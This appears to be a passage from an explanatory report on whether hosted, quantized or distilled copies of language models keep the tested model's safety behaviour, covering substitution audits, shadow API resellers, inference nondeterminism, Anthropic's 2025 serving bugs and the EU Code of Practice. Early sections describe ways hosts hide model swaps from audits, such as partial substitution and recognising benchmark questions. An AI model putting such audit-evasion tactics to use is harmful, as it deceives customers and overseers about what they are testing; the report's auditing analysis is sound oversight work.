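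A host can also hide a substitution by using the cheaper model for only some requests. If it swaps the model for a share ρ of requests, the distance in Gao and colleagues' test is ρ² times that of a full swap, so replacing one request in ten leaves 1% of the distance. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists this tactic alongside quantizing the model and recognising benchmark questions so that the real model can answer them. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) reports that a study of audits for model substitution found output-based checks unreliable against quantized or partial substitution.

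Newer tests do better by looking at single replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for a range of legitimate settings, because honest hosts don't all serve a model in the same way. A reply from a substitute model tends to look unusual for the claimed model at any temperature setting. On 26 honest endpoints for two open models, one from Alibaba and one from Google, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It is more useful to a customer who suspects fraud than to a safety researcher, because a legitimate change of settings can still change how often a model refuses.

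Stronger checks need the host's cooperation. For example, the host can commit to compact fingerprints of the model's activations, which let a validator detect a change of model, prompt or precision. Downloaded files are easier to audit than hosted services. *Broken on Arrival* describes work by Liu and Tsai that tests whether quantized files on Hugging Face can be reproduced bit for bit from the publisher's own full-precision files.

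### Moonshot AI's checks of other hosts

A developer can investigate further than an outsider because it runs the official service and can talk to the hosts' engineers. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests other companies' copies of its Kimi K2 models on tool calling, in which the model uses another program, for example to run a search. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the check sends the official set of prompts to a host and measures how closely the model matches the official service in when it calls a tool and in what format.

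In the results for K2 Thinking from November 2025, the official service made 1,958 tool calls and the host Fireworks made 1,703, or 13% fewer. Every call from both had the correct format, so a check of format alone would have missed the difference. Sampling at a temperature of 1 probably explains some of it.

Quantization is not the only reason a model may do worse on one host than on another. An engineer who ran K2 on vLLM, a widely used serving program, could not at first match the official service's tool calling. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends using versions of the model with updated chat templates. Template errors could also affect refusal, since Budathoki and colleagues found that student models' refusals depended strongly on the template.

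Moonshot AI later expanded the programme. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes tests of image input, tool calls and programming, and long mathematics problems meant to expose quantization damage that short benchmarks miss. The company also works with the developers of serving software to fix faults in the software itself, gives hosts early access to new models and plans a public leaderboard. None of the tests measures refusal, so a host could pass them all with a build that complies with harmful requests more often.

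### Safety tests on resold access

One audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), did measure safety. It studied "shadow APIs", a riskier kind of service that resells access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where the replies come from. Shadow APIs are popular where the official service is expensive or unavailable.

Researchers use shadow APIs too. Among 92 projects that called language models over the internet, all from two 2024 conferences, 21 used at least one shadow API. Tracing the addresses of those APIs through other code led to 17 services and 187 papers.

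The team tested three of the resellers in depth. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google and about 37% through each reseller. The resellers' harmfulness scores ranged from 0.23 points below the official service's score to nearly twice that score. The team also used a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its answers to carefully chosen questions. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed the test and another three deviated substantially.

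Zhang and colleagues caution that a difference in behaviour doesn't identify its cause, and that even a fingerprint matching another model only supports the suspicion of a swap. They chose popular resellers rather than a random sample, so the failure rate may not apply to other services, and it doesn't apply to established hosts of open models. Even so, a jailbreak study that used one of these services may have measured the safety of a different model from the one it names.

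### How other people's requests change a reply

Even an honest host with the right weights doesn't always give the same answer. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the order in which it adds them can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of the variation in hosted models' outputs to changes in how many requests a chip processes at once. When there are many requests, each of the chip's cores can work through a whole sum alone. When there are too few to keep every core busy, the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, so the exact numbers behind one person's reply depend on how many other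 people are using the service.

The company sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an MoE model, with greedy decoding (a temperature of 0). It got 80 different replies, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company used software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 replies were the same.

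LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for SGLang, another serving program. In one test, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode but always just one in deterministic mode. Deterministic inference is slower, however, which gives a busy host a reason not to use it. In Thinking Machines' test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions.

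In MoE models, a tiny rounding difference can also change which expert the router selects when two have nearly equal scores at the cut-off. This changes the layer's output by much more than the rounding difference itself. The four experts that gpt-oss-20b selects have similar mixing weights, so swapping one replaces about a quarter of what the experts contribute. DeepSeek-V3 selects experts in 58 layers for every token, or 58,000 times in a 1,000-token reply. If one in 10,000 of these selections were close enough to flip, about six would change in each reply of that length.

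Thinking Machines didn't record which experts the model used. But fixing the order of addition made every reply identical, so routing can at most have amplified differences caused by rounding.

Neither company measured refusal, and nobody seems to have directly measured how server load affects a safety score. The closest evidence is Kaya's test of 8-bit builds, where small numerical changes altered some individual labels but hardly changed the overall compliance rate. Server load should likewise have little effect on an average over hundreds of requests, though nobody has confirmed this for a large MoE model.

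Single answers are less dependable. Suppose the split in the Feynman test had been 992 refusals and eight compliant replies. A tester who asked once would almost certainly see a refusal, and would need about 370 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a compliant reply. A service that received the request a million times would produce about 8,000 compliant replies.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Serving faults can do much more than change the order of addition. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had gotten worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the company found three separate bugs in a service that runs on three hardware platforms.

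The first bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second put odd characters or broken code into some replies. The third, a compiler error in the step that picks out the most probable next tokens, made the system choose poor ones too often. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

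According to the timeline in FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*, Anthropic corrected the misrouting on 4 September, but the fix wasn't complete on Google's cloud until 16 September and on Amazon's until 18 September. During those two weeks, customers who asked for the same model could get different behaviour depending on where they bought it.

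In a passage that Willison quotes from *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic attributed the problems to bugs alone and said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. These accounts don't report any effect on safety, but the third bug could plausibly have had one, because refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. A safety test that Anthropic ran before release could not have detected any of the three bugs, because they arose later, in the service.

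### Precision and versions in developers' documents

Developers could remove some of this uncertainty by stating which weights they tested, at what precision, and whether their service runs the same ones. When a developer releases an open model in 4 bits, as with gpt-oss and Kimi K3, a safety test of the published files covers the weights that people download. For closed models, including 2026 flagships such as GPT-6 Astra, outsiders can't tell whether the tested and served copies have the same precision.

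Developers may not run every safety test on the smaller versions of a model. The gpt-oss model card gives separate refusal and jailbreak results for the 20-billion- and 120-billion-weight versions. But when OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it, it used only the larger version. That is reasonable if the danger comes from the information a model has learned, because the smaller version has learned less. The same reasoning would not justify skipping the smaller version's refusal tests, because safety training can affect models of different sizes differently.

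### The EU Code on "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union's rules include a version of this reasoning. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 offers a voluntary way to meet them. The Code's third chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) counts about 33 models above that threshold and gives the maximum fine for breaching the Act as 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

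The threshold is based on the amount of computation used in training, so sparse models are less likely to reach it. Based on Zhao and colleagues' figures for operations per token, training the dense Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Training the sparse DeepSeek-V3 on the same number of tokens would take only 3.8 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, even though it is larger, with 671 billion weights.

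The Code relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The developer makes this comparison for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons. A reference model must meet three conditions:

1. Its developer released it before the Code's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report on it.
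2. The company making the comparison has sufficient insight into its architecture, capabilities, propensities and safety measures. The Code assumes this for a company's own models, and for others if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

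1. The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about than with the reference model.
2. On light-weight benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk, all its scores are lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
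3. There are no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safety measures that could reasonably be foreseen to raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

Developers must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information. If the reference model loses its status, they have six months to find another or to meet the duties in full.

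A model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluation for that risk, and its developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also doesn't have to update its report to the AI Office every six months. A qualifying model doesn't need a public summary of the report either. The developer must still assess the risks, run its own evaluations before release and justify the comparison in its report.

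These provisions mention neither quantization nor distillation. An earlier template by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has the heading "Safely derived models". The template that METR (2025) based on the final Code has "Similarly safe or safer models" instead. Under the final text, a model derived by quantization or distillation has to meet the same conditions as any other.

When a developer compares models, "model" means a single version, so a company could compare its 4-bit version with its 16-bit one. Elsewhere, the word generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including those in wide use, so a developer whose customers mostly get a quantized version should include that version in the assessment. The report to the AI Office must also describe the versions on the market and how their risks and safety measures differ.

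### How well the conditions fit the evidence

The benchmark condition works well for dangers that depend on knowledge, because a 4-bit build or small student that scores lower on biology will usually be less help to someone making a weapon. It could also expose failed unlearning, since the accuracy that 4-bit rounding restored in *Forgetting That Sticks* is probably too large to count as negligible. But the developer would have to run the benchmark on the rounded version and compare the result with the unlearned model before rounding.

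However, capability scores are a poor guide to refusal, as Kadadekar and Kaya found for quantized builds. Budathoki and colleagues found that distillation on harmless data also weakened refusal in their student models. All of these models are far below the Code's threshold, but the results show that a model can pass a capability comparison and still have weaker safeguards.

The third condition ought to cover this, because it includes propensities and safety measures. Its weakness is the word "known", since a company that never compares refusals before and after quantization will know of no difference. A regulator could reply that the published experiments make a difference foreseeable after 4-bit quantization and after distillation, and that the required safety margin must allow for it. This seems the better reading, but the text doesn't say so explicitly.

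The margin of error is also vague. If two models were equally capable and a developer ran ten independent benchmarks, the new model would score lower on all ten only about once in 1,000 tries, so some tolerance is necessary. But a model that qualifies can later serve as a reference model, so small increases could add up over several releases.

The main argument for the relief is that testing every version would take too much of evaluators' time. The Code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations of a systemic risk, and it requires every developer to consider four such risks. At 20 days each, evaluating six versions of a model would take 480 working days of team time, though several teams could share the work. Qualified outside evaluators are also scarce enough that the Code makes an exception for developers who can't find any. Testing a sixth version of an old model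 would leave them less time for a new and more capable one. Most experiments on 8-bit versions support the relief, because refusal and unlearning usually changed little.

However, the developer decides whether its own model qualifies for the relief, and if it decides the model does, it excludes the people most likely to find a mistake. The evidence for 4-bit and distilled models isn't strong enough to justify granting the relief on capability scores alone. The case for it would be much stronger if the Code explicitly required a paired comparison of refusals on a few hundred prompts, which would cost far less than a full evaluation.

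### Builds made by other companies

Most of these duties don't apply to people who convert models after release. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Even then, a provider's obligations are limited to the modification, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

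This threshold makes sense for fine-tuning, where a small company could not reasonably repeat a large developer's risk assessment. Quantization always falls far below it. Some quantizers need only 128 samples of text. At 2,000 tokens per sample, running these through DeepSeek-V3 once takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations. That is less than a millionth of the threshold, which is a third of the computation needed to train the model. Many quantizers make several passes, but they still stay far below the threshold. The groups that repackage models on Hugging Face can therefore publish 4-bit builds of the largest open models without becoming providers, and these rules don't require them to check whether the builds still refuse harmful requests.
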